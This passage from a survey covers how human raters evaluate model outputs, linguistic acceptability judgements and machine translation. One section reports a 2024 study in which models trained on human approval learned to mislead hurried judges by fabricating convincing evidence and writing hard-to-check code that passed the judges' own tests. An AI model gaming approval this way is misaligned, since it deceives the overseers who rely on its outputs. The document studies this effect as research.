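| Human-likeness | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The gap between agreement within guidelines and agreement across them is clearest for human-likeness. For information content, the gap among the four pairs comes from one pair whose workers agreed unusually well (0.54). Without that pair, workers agreed slightly more across guidelines (0.26) than within them (0.23).

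Lee and colleagues conclude that raising agreement within groups can make the groups differ more from each other. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because every pair tried to raise agreement. Pairs who had written down their first thoughts instead might have differed just as much. The experiment does show that two groups can use the same name for a quality but score different things.

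Lee and colleagues also cite a starker case from SummEval, a 2021 study of automatic summaries. Crowd workers agreed reasonably well with one another, and so did experts, but the two groups' scores were uncorrelated. At least one group cannot have been measuring the intended quality, and it is impossible to tell which from the agreement figures alone.

### Length, grammar and tone

A more direct check on construct validity is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the ratings change as they should. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. The versions differed in length and in the kind of error they contained. The major factual errors were obvious; for example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

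A group of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A version that leads another by 100 points has an expected score of 64% against it, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
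| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Grammatical errors, about 50 words | 921 | 855 |

Crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones; the long answers had an expected score of 58%. Some preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer can hold more useful detail. But when both answers were long, the correct one had an expected score of only 59% against the one with major errors, compared with 83% among experts. The expert ratings are rough, because some versions of the answers appeared in only about 28 expert comparisons, and the experts' degrees did not guarantee that they knew the subject.

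The request to pick the better answer was vague, but a clearer question doesn't help much if raters fail to check the facts. When Wu and Aji had crowd workers judge accuracy separately, short answers with major errors scored 955 and short correct answers scored 963.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters also have trouble judging qualities separately. They showed crowd workers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these as less relevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and that it influences each specific judgement. Inattention probably does not explain the result, since the workers rated the misplaced answer lower than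 the one next to it over 97% of the time.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound cautious or assertive. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
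| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers ranked them in the reverse order. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, so a few different verdicts could change their ranking. They also knew what they were testing. The finding that crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers is much firmer because the gap is so large.

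The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for marking seven kinds of error in two answers, and median pay across all the experiments was over £13 an hour. If error marking paid at about that rate, a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look anything up.

These error rates are out of date, since both studies used models from 2023. The weakness in the raters is less likely to have gone away, because a better model doesn't give them more time to check its claims. The statistical corrections for style that some leaderboards apply can remove the average advantage of a long or confident answer, but they can't identify which confident answers were wrong.

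### Training a model on approval

Ratings can become less valid when developers use them to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the original model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. Approval is normally some evidence of correctness, because correct answers tend to look convincing. But the training rewards whatever earns approval, so if raters approve of wrong answers that include an invented quotation, the model will produce more of them, and approval becomes weaker evidence of correctness.

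Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One small model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. For each task, people judged answers given before and after RLHF to 250 randomly chosen questions, without being told which version they were reading. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

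For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from Arena votes. The team had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
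|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

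Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and judges approve 80% of the correct ones. If they also approve 41.0% of the wrong answers, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct. If they approve 65.1% of the wrong answers, that chance falls to 55%, hardly better than the 50% it would be without judges.

The judges' comments suggest that the reading model misled them after training by defending wrong answers more consistently and fabricating more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed them all. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward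 caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

Raters had three minutes, too little time for most people to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is several thousand words. The correct answers came from groups of three to five human judges with no time limit. The experiment therefore shows how training can exploit hurried raters, and careful ones may resist better. The models were small, and the programming reward was only a stand-in for approval, though its correlation with the students' verdicts (0.59) was close to the correlation between different students' verdicts (0.63).

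A check of how well raters catch errors can go out of date. Raters who caught most errors in last year's model may miss many more in a model trained on their approval, so researchers need to test them again on the new model's outputs.

### Disagreement as error or information

A crowd worker who overlooks a false claim has made a mistake, but two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both be reporting their views accurately. Researchers dispute how far to treat disagreement as error, to remove, or as information, to keep. Kraus and Kroll argue that it depends on the task, and they adopt a three-way division from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein:

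- **Manifest content** is on the surface, such as whether an answer mentions a deadline. Each item has one correct label.
- **Latent pattern content** takes some interpretation, but written guidelines can define it fairly well. Deciding what an image shows is an example, and some images are truly ambiguous.
- **Latent projective content** requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs, as when they judge whether a remark is sexist.

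One reason to treat disagreement as error is that people slip, get tired and misread instructions on every task. If an answer omits a required deadline, a rater who calls it complete has made a mistake, not offered a different perspective. Treating all ratings as equally valid also leaves no way to identify bad raters. Combining ratings often improves accuracy. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time.

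By the same arithmetic, majority voting can also make ratings less accurate. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, as may happen with a well-disguised error, the majority is right just 35% of the time. Hosking and colleagues combined error marks by taking the most common verdict, so some workers may have spotted false claims and been outvoted. This is a problem for Kraus and Kroll's view that disagreement about manifest content merely obscures the true label. It is sensible to check a claim when even one rater in four reports a factual error in it.

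The case for treating disagreement as information is strongest for projective content. Suppose half the raters rate an answer 1 out of 5 for offensiveness and half rate it 5. The average of 3 describes nobody's opinion, and a majority label would depend on who happened to be in the sample. A company that wants to know how the public will react needs to see the split. Strict rules could make the raters agree, but then the scores would reflect the rules and no longer predict the public's reaction. Kraus and Kroll therefore advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. They also reject the view that every response is equally valid, because even subjective ratings contain careless mistakes.

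Much of the dispute depends on whether anything besides the raters' own reactions could settle who is right. Raters who disagree about a deadline can check a government website, but they have no such source for whether a tone is too cold. Many common rating questions, such as "How helpful is this answer?", mix both kinds of judgement, so the three-way division is easier to apply to separate questions about accuracy and tone than to a single overall score.

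### Telling noise from a difference of opinion

Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot study, then considering whether each disagreement came from a mistake, an unclear instruction or personal judgement. They suggest checking whether clearer instructions resolve it. This check is useful but not decisive, because disagreement that disappears under a new rule was not necessarily noise. The pairs in Lee and colleagues' study resolved real differences about human-likeness by adopting arbitrary rules.

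A better test starts by having the same raters judge the disputed items again after a delay, since an opinion should mostly persist. For scores, researchers can compare the gap between different raters with the gap between one rater's two scores. In the English–Japanese translation ratings, when raters saw one translation at a time, the average gap was 20.0 points between raters and 9.7 points between one rater's two scores. If the two sets of gaps have similarly shaped distributions, variance grows with the square of the average gap, so raters' own inconsistency accounts for about a quarter of the disagreement (9.7²/20.0²) and stable differences between raters account for the rest.

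A rater can be consistently strict or consistently mistaken, so stable disagreement does not establish a difference of opinion. Researchers should next show each rater the strongest reason for the opposite verdict and any evidence that can be checked. They should do this in writing and without revealing how many people hold each view, so that nobody changes their mind just to fit in. If a rater called the grant answer complete but changes the verdict on seeing the deadline on the scheme's website, the first verdict was an error, whereas a rater who sees the same page and still prefers the friendlier answer has a different priority.

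Finally, a fresh group of raters can judge the items still in dispute. If the disagreement is real, the new raters should split in roughly the same proportions, and the split may follow a characteristic such as their age or whether they have ever applied for a grant. The researchers can then correct the factual errors and report the remaining split as percentages, for instance that 60% preferred the friendlier answer and 40% the drier one.

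## Informal and controlled judgements compared in linguistics

Linguistics is unusual in having a record of informal judgements that researchers can test later. Theories of grammar rest largely on acceptability judgements, which are reports of how good a sentence sounds to a native speaker. Linguists have traditionally made these judgements themselves, often after asking a few colleagues, and put an asterisk before any sentence they found unacceptable. They call a pair of similar sentences a contrast when they think one sounds worse, as with "The men are leaving" and "The men is leaving". Journals have published thousands of these judgements, so researchers can show the same sentences to untrained speakers under controlled conditions and see whether they agree with the linguists.

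*Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research* (Gibson and Fedorenko, 2010) argued that linguists' own judgements cannot be trusted. Researchers may explain away judgements that don't fit their theory, colleagues who know the theory may give judgements that fit it, and anyone may respond to subtle signs of what the researcher hopes to hear. It cites theories that explain why "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?", although experiments had failed to find this difference.

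Culicover and Jackendoff (2010), in *Quantitative methods alone are not enough*, accepted that judgements are open to bias. But they thought that requiring an experiment for every judgement would cripple linguistics, especially for languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They also criticised one of the experiments, which had compared "what who carried" with "what who carried when". They thought it should also have included "what who carried last week", which sounded worse to them than either. Tested raters and good statistics would not make up for leaving out a comparison like this.

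Neither side could show how often informal judgement fails, because both argued from examples they had picked.

### A random sample of published judgements

Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) drew the examples for *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* at random from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax. They estimated that between 2001 and 2010 the journal printed about 1,743 English sentences with ordinary acceptability judgements, roughly half of its English data. The rest were mostly judgements about what a sentence means or whom a pronoun refers to, which they did not test.

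They drew 150 sentences that authors had marked as unacceptable or doubtful and paired each with a more acceptable counterpart, usually from the same article. They wrote eight versions of each pair with different words, so that one odd word could not decide the result. They recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks. The table shows the results for the final 148 pairs, as summarised in *SNAP judgments* (Mahowald, Graff and colleagues, 2016).

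| Task | What participants did | Contrasts that converged |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | Rated each sentence as a multiple of a reference sentence worth 100 | 127 (86%) |
| Seven-point scale | Rated each sentence from 1 to 7 | 130 (88%) |
| Forced choice | Chose the more acceptable sentence of the pair | 140 (95%) |

A contrast converged if participants showed a statistically significant preference for the same sentence as the linguist, in a model that allowed for variation between participants and between wordings. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the forced-choice figure because that task is the most sensitive and the closest to how linguists work. Convergence ranged from 85% to 99% across the three tasks and five kinds of analysis. The 99% figure includes any difference in the right direction, however small.

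The published article reports a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.8 points for the 95% figure, which would put the upper limit above 100%. A standard confidence interval for 140 successes out of 148 is about 90% to 97%.

Each contrast can meet this standard fairly easily. About 100 people judged each pair, and in a simple test with 100 choices, a split of 61 to 39 is significant. Convergence therefore means that the linguist was right about which sentence most people prefer, even if many people prefer the other.

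Four of the eight contrasts that failed under forced choice were significantly reversed. For example, a linguist had accepted "There is likely to appear a man" and rejected "There is likely a man to appear", but participants preferred the second sentence in all three tasks. Sprouse and colleagues warn that these reversals don't show who was wrong, since untrained readers may misread a sentence if they don't know the intended intonation.

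Informal and controlled judgements can agree and still be wrong, because the same confusion can affect both methods. Thiberge and Hemforth (2025), in *Good French isn't always best*, studied different ways of asking questions in French. Speakers distinguished forms that count as "good French" from those that suit everyday conversation, but they could not express this difference on a single acceptability scale. Linguists and the public might agree on such a scale because they all learned the same rules at school.

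### Whether 95% is good enough

The case for relying on informal judgement can be set out in five steps:

1. The sampled contrasts represent the evidence behind theories of syntax.
2. A controlled experiment would expose a bad informal judgement by showing no difference or a reversed one.
3. About 95% of the contrasts pass this test.
4. An error rate of about 5% is tolerable, because experimental psychologists accept the same risk of a false positive.
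5. Testing every contrast would therefore cost more than it is worth.

Sprouse and colleagues provide the evidence for the third step but offer the fourth only as a reasonable starting point. They do not draw the conclusion, and they say explicitly that they are not telling linguists to be satisfied with 5%.

Mahowald, Gibson and colleagues reject the fourth step. A psychologist who accepts a 5% risk has tested a particular effect and can report how large it was. An informal judgement usually comes with no data, so a reader cannot tell which 5% to doubt. They calculate that the average article, with about 33 English examples, contains 1.64 questionable judgements. That figure is probably too high, because the 5% refers to pairs of sentences. If 33 examples form 16 pairs, the expected number is about 0.8.

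An error also does more harm when more of a theory relies on it. One of the reversed contrasts came from a 2003 article by Colin Phillips, who had modified his main analysis to account for it. He told Sprouse and colleagues that the reversal could strengthen that analysis, because if the participants were right, the mistaken judgement had made his theory more complicated than necessary.

The first step is also open to dispute, because many published contrasts are too obvious to get wrong. The journal sample includes the pair "Wallace and Greg like each other" and "Each other like Wallace and Greg". Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, argue that such cases make a random sample hard to interpret, since critics worry about the subtle contrasts.

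Mahowald and colleagues later separated obvious contrasts from subtle ones in a new sample of 100 from the same journal and decade. Five coders, including two of the study's authors, labelled each contrast and settled their disagreements without looking at the results. In a forced-choice experiment, the results agreed with the informal judgements for 98% of the obvious contrasts but only 86% of the subtle ones. The 14% failure rate for subtle contrasts was almost three times the 5% in the original study. Before the coders discussed their labels, any two of them agreed on average only 68% of the time, so a linguist who tests only the doubtful cases may overlook some of them.

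### Effect sizes and a five-person test

Of the 100 contrasts in the new sample, 92 converged in the forced-choice task and 92 in a rating task. Eighty-nine converged in both tasks, and 95 in at least one.

The effects varied widely in size. In the forced-choice task, participants chose the linguist's preferred sentence more than 90% of the time for 52 contrasts, and more than 75% of the time for 81. For six contrasts, participants chose the other sentence more often, significantly so for two. Mahowald and colleagues found no gap in the results that would separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences. Linguists often write as if there were one, marking unacceptable sentences with an asterisk that doesn't show whether 60% or 99% of speakers would agree.

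One of their exclusion rules may have raised these figures. They removed anyone who agreed with the linguists on fewer than 60% of the pairs, reasoning that such people were probably not doing the task. That is plausible, but the rule could also have removed people who really disagreed. Sprouse and colleagues did not remove anyone based on their answers, so this problem does not affect their 95% figure.

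Mahowald and colleagues then used their results to design a much smaller test for contrasts that a linguist already believes are clear. The linguist writes five versions of the contrast with different words and shows each to a different person who doesn't know the hypothesis. Each person chooses the better sentence. If all five choose as predicted, the linguist can report the result as it stands. Otherwise, she should look for a pattern in the versions that failed and run a larger experiment.

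Five people are enough only because the calculation also uses the record of earlier contrasts. In the 100 contrasts, a linguist's confidence was worth about as much as seven earlier votes, 5.9 for the predicted sentence and 1.1 against. After five unanimous votes, the estimated share of people who prefer the predicted sentence is

(5.9 + 5) / (7 + 5) = 0.91

with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1. Without the earlier record, the linguist would need 12 unanimous votes to reach the same lower limit.

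To check the procedure, the team repeatedly drew five choices at random from the data for each contrast. On average, 54 of the 100 contrasts gave a unanimous result. In the full experiment, those contrasts had an average preference of 92%, and only 0.2% of them leaned the wrong way. The test missed 23% of the contrasts with a true preference above 90%, but a miss only leads to an unnecessary larger experiment. The check is weakened by its use of the same 100 contrasts that had supplied the earlier record.

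The linguist also can't keep repeating the test until it gives the predicted result. If speakers are evenly split, the chance that five people will all choose the predicted sentence is about 3% in one test, but the chance of this happening at least once in five tests is about 15%.

### Other languages and single sentences

Many native speakers, including colleagues, conference audiences and reviewers, see an English example before a journal publishes it. Linzen and Oseki suspected that judgements in other languages get less scrutiny. Linzen, a native speaker of Hebrew, and Oseki, a native speaker of Japanese, each picked 14 published contrasts in their own language that they found doubtful and four obvious ones for comparison. For Hebrew, 76 volunteers rated the sentences from 1 to 7, and for Japanese, 98 did.

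All the obvious contrasts replicated, but only seven of the doubtful Hebrew contrasts and ten of the doubtful Japanese ones did. Two of the Hebrew failures were significant differences in the opposite direction. Linzen and Oseki chose the doubtful contrasts because they distrusted them, so these figures are not error rates for either language. The figures do show that a single informed reader can find bad judgements fairly efficiently. This supports Linzen and Oseki's proposal for an open review system, with experiments only where linguists disagree.

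The evidence that peer review explains the difference is weaker. All four Japanese contrasts from specialist East Asian journals, where reviewers were more likely to speak the language, replicated. The four that did not replicate came from books or general journals. Linzen and Oseki call this evidence anecdotal.

In *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, Juzek and Häussler (2020) questioned the reliance on sentence pairs. Linguists also compare sentences across pairs and articles, so judgements of single sentences should be reliable too. Juzek and Häussler had 111 people rate 100 unpaired sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the sentences had an asterisk.

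The average ratings of 20 sentences fell on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the linguists' judgements, or 15 after adjusting for how each person used the scale. For example, "I read something yesterday John had recommended" averaged 6.08, although it was marked unacceptable with an asterisk, and "John is much taller than Mary than Bill is" averaged 2.50, although it had no asterisk. Individual ratings agreed with the linguists' judgements with a kappa of 0.457, which corresponds to about 73% agreement.

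Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes by the linguists. A sentence can follow the rules of grammar but be so hard to read that people rate it poorly. The number of mismatches also depends on the method. When Sprouse and colleagues checked their own sentences one at a time, only about 10% fell on the wrong side of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, but they had placed that boundary where it gave the fewest mismatches.

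Verdicts on single sentences are harder to compare. In Linzen and Oseki's data, one Hebrew sentence marked unacceptable with an asterisk averaged 6.06, while an unmarked sentence from a different contrast averaged 4.03. Both contrasts replicated because each linguist had correctly judged which sentence in the pair was better. An asterisk can therefore correctly identify the worse sentence in a pair but be misleading when sentences from different pairs are compared.

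### Whether the same conditions hold for model outputs

Informal judgement probably worked well in English syntax because the judges were trained, most effects were large, the sentences came in closely matched pairs, and other speakers checked the results. None of these studies varied the four conditions one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each contributed. The studies also didn't test people who rate chatbots, so applying their results to model outputs is an inference.

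Training may matter least when people judge whether language sounds natural. As a group, untrained speakers agreed with the linguists on most contrasts, because native speakers already know what sounds natural in their language. Untested raters can probably also tell whether a chatbot's answer sounds natural. But they may not be able to tell whether it is true, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers showed, because that depends on facts they may not know.

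Large effects are less likely when people compare leading models. If people prefer one chatbot's answers 55% of the time, a single rater judging one random prompt has only a 55% chance of picking that chatbot, and a majority of five raters, each with a different prompt, has a 59% chance. Informal judgement is much safer when the difference is obvious, such as when one model often replies in the wrong language.

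The third condition holds only partly, even when raters see two answers side by side. The sentences in a linguist's pair differ as little as possible, but two chatbots' answers usually differ in length, tone and content at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a preference. Scoring one answer alone is closer to Juzek and Häussler's test, where the public and the linguists often disagreed. Researchers can recreate a close pair by editing one feature of an answer, as Wu and Aji did.

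Peers are also less able to check ratings of model outputs than judgements about sentences. Anyone who speaks the language can check a printed sentence in seconds, but ratings of model outputs are often reported as averages, without the outputs. A screenshot of an output on Reddit is easier to judge, but readers can't tell whether the poster picked an unusual case.

The five-person test's estimate of 0.91 would have to be recalculated for chatbots, because it depends on the linguists' good record. If a researcher expects two chatbots to be evenly matched and gives that expectation the weight of 20 earlier votes, ten for each, five unanimous votes would raise the estimate for the preferred chatbot only to (10 + 5) / (20 + 5), or 0.60. The test is more useful for checking overconfidence. A researcher who thinks one model is obviously better can show five outsiders a different pair of answers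 each, with the model names hidden, and run a larger study if any of them disagrees.

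## Crowd workers and professional translators compared in machine translation

Rating machine translations is closer to evaluating chatbots than judging grammar is, because the raters assess a model's output. Researchers have also asked crowd workers and professional translators to rate the same translations, which helps show how much the rater's skill matters. Much of this work responded to a claim that a machine had matched human translators.

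### The 2018 parity claim

Microsoft (2018) announced that its researchers had built a system that translated sentences from Chinese news into English as well as a person. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) presented the evidence and defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations.

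Hassan and colleagues used 15 bilingual crowd workers in each round. Workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, without the rest of the article. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them. The best machine system averaged 69.0, and a human translation that the researchers had commissioned averaged 68.5.

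This study was more controlled than most published evaluations, and the team ran it six times. Three rounds used the same sentences and almost the same workers, and the team pooled these three for the headline scores. The other three used new sentences. In five of the six rounds, the human translation had a higher standardised score than any of Microsoft's three research systems, though never significantly.

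### The re-tests

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues pointed out that half of the Chinese test sentences were originally written in English. People had translated them into Chinese for the test set, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank a human translation and machine translations from Microsoft and Google. The raters could see the source sentences before and after the one being judged. For sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly above Microsoft's. For sentences first written in English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher than the human translation, but the difference was not significant.

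On the Chinese originals, the gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was almost three times as large for the professionals as for the researchers, and only the professionals' gap was significant. The professionals also agreed more with each other, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130. Both kappas are low, and the professionals' comes from a single pair of people. The comparison group were researchers, so this did not directly test crowd workers.

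Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the crowd workers' original scores. On the sentences first written in Chinese, these workers had rated the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's. The evidence was borderline, with a p-value of 0.06 in a model of all the sentences and below 0.05 in a model of the Chinese originals alone. But it suggests that the parity result came partly from the choice of texts, and that the same raters would have favoured the human translation if all the texts had been Chinese originals.

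Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested how context affects ratings. Professional translators saw the human translation and Microsoft's machine translation, either as single sentences or as whole articles, and chose the one that better conveyed the meaning.

| What the professionals saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
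|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The professionals' preference for the human translation was statistically significant only when they rated whole articles. With single sentences, they could not tell the two translations apart any better than the crowd workers had. Some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. In one article, Microsoft's system translated one event's name as the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

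The ratings also depended on what raters were asked. Hassan and colleagues had asked only about meaning. When another group of professionals judged how well the English read, without seeing the Chinese, they preferred the human translation even for single sentences.

The result also depended on which human translation the machine translation was compared with. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation from a different agency, which edited it heavily for smooth English. When professionals judged how well the meaning was conveyed, they did not significantly prefer this translation to the machine's, even when they rated whole articles. A bilingual member of the team then checked all three translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced them, and found errors in 118 of the machine's sentences, 81 of the first human translation's and 103 of the second's.

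These re-tests had only four or five raters per question and covered one language pair, but something similar happened with English–Czech. At the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares systems every year, one system significantly outscored the human translation. In 2019, the organisers used only original source texts and showed raters the surrounding document, and the same system scored significantly below the human translation.

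### How error marking works

The professionals in these re-tests mostly gave overall verdicts. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professionals mark individual errors instead. They adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects. A rater reads each segment, usually a sentence, as part of its document and works through these steps:

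1. Highlight the exact words that are wrong, up to five errors per segment.
2. Give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a subcategory.
3. Give it a severity. A major error could confuse or mislead the reader, a minor one is noticeable but does not change the meaning, and a neutral mark records a personal preference.

Fixed weights then turn the marks into points. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a neutral mark 0. If a segment is too garbled for the rater to pick out separate errors, it gets a single mark worth 25 points. A segment's score is the sum of its points, so lower scores are better.

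Suppose a French notice tells people to send their application before 30 June, and the translation reads "Your application is to be sent by you before 30 July , or it will be refused."

| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 July" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "is to be sent by you" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the comma | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
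| Total | | | 6.1 |

If a second rater marks only the date (5 points) and a third marks only the awkward phrase (1 point), the segment's average is 4.0. A system's score is the average over all its segments.

The rater never has to decide what a 4 out of 6 means, but choosing the weights still takes judgement. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. Their choice doesn't show that readers mind a wrong date five times as much as an awkward phrase. The exact weight probably has little effect on the ranking, since counting major errors alone put the systems in almost the same order.

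### The same translations under four evaluations

Freitag and colleagues applied this method to translations from WMT 2020, with 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English. They compared ten sets of translations in each language pair, some of them produced by humans. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also scored the translations from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect).

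| Evaluation | Raters | Method | Average ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign, English–German | 100 researchers and translators | 0–100, compared with the source | 0.47 |
| Original campaign, Chinese–English | 115 crowd workers | 0–100, compared with a human translation | 0.86 |
| Crowd workers on the short scale | 276 for German, 70 for Chinese | 0–6 | 1 |
| Professionals on the short scale | 6 per language pair | 0–6 | 3 |
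| Professionals marking errors | 6 others per language pair | MQM | 3 |

The next table shows where the human translations ranked. Translation P was a deliberately free paraphrase of an existing human translation.

| Human translation | Original campaign | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
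| English–German P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English A | Not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The original campaign's scores correlated weakly with the MQM scores for English–German and negatively for Chinese–English. The negative correlation is mainly due to human translation B, which came last in the campaign but second under MQM. Among the eight machine systems, the two rankings agreed weakly, putting 18 of 28 pairs in the same order.

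The campaign's method may explain why translation B did so badly. Its crowd workers compared each output with another human translation instead of the Chinese source, so a correct translation with different wording could look wrong. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that later crowd workers also gave lower ranks to human translations that diverged from the reference, and favoured literal machine translations.

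The English–German campaign used researchers and translators as raters, although Freitag and colleagues treat its weak correlation as further evidence against crowd workers. The campaign also collected only about 670 ratings per system.

### What skill changed and what the procedure changed

Comparing the crowd workers and professionals who used the same 0–6 scale is a fairer test of skill. Both groups could see the source text and the whole document, but only the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system. The crowd workers ranked two machine systems above the English–German paraphrase and five above Chinese–English translation B.

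For English–German, the gap between the best and worst systems was 1.84 points in the professionals' ratings and 0.46 in the crowd workers'. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one. This made the professionals' averages more precise, but it can't explain their larger gap, because extra ratings don't systematically widen such gaps. The most likely explanation is that the crowd workers missed errors that the professionals noticed. A crowd that had passed a translation test might have done better.

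Professionals who used the scale and professionals who marked errors ranked the systems almost identically, with one swap for English–German and one tie for Chinese–English. On single segments, the correlation between the two methods was only about 0.5 (Kendall's tau), so, ignoring ties, they ordered about three-quarters of pairs the same way. Different people used each method, so some of this disagreement comes from the raters rather than from the procedures.

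Freitag and colleagues write that marking errors made the advantage of human translations more visible. The 0–6 scale and MQM error points have different units, so one way to compare them is to express the gap between the lowest-ranked human translation and the best machine translation as a share of the full range of system scores. For Chinese–English, the gap is 58% of the range under both methods. For English–German, it is 20% on the scale and 27% under MQM, so the human advantage grew somewhat for that pair.

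Raters' skill therefore changed which systems ranked highest, while error marking mainly added detail. For instance, English–German machine systems lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslation as human translations A and B, but less than half as many for adding content that was not in the source. A developer could use this detail to decide what to fix, but could not do so from an average of 3.95 out of 6.

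This conclusion depends partly on treating MQM as the standard. Freitag and colleagues call it a "platinum standard" and judge the other methods by how well they match it. The second group of professionals reached nearly the same ranking without marking errors, which provides some independent support. However, professional translators may share preferences that ordinary readers don't have, and neither group's ratings can rule this out.

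The raters also differed in severity. In Chinese–English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. Each rater judged all ten systems on the same documents, so these differences should have had little effect on the ranking.

Most automatic metrics matched the raters' MQM ranking better than the original human scores did. But when the comparison included human translations, the metrics' average correlation with MQM for English–German fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The metrics ranked machine systems fairly well but did not reflect the higher quality of the human translations.

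### How many ratings a stable ranking needs

Professional translators are expensive, so Freitag and colleagues used simulations to estimate how few ratings would be enough. They aimed for an average Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data, which allows about two of the 45 pairs to be reversed. This is a looser target than a high stable ranking probability. With one rating per segment and three consecutive segments from each document, they needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

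The Chinese–English figure is probably higher because the systems were so close in quality. Seven of the eight machine systems had MQM scores between 5.03 and 5.48. The test set had only 2,000 segments, so one professional rating per segment would have fallen well short of that figure. The original campaign had about 1,720 ratings per system, from less skilled raters. These numbers are specific to the systems of 2020, and researchers comparing models that are closer in quality would need more ratings.

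They also found that, with 900 ratings per system, rating three segments from each of many documents ranked the systems more accurately than rating longer stretches from fewer documents.

### Errors that professionals miss

The systems in these studies date from 2017 to 2020, so their error rates can't be applied to current models. As translations improve, raters have fewer and subtler errors to find, so missing one matters more.

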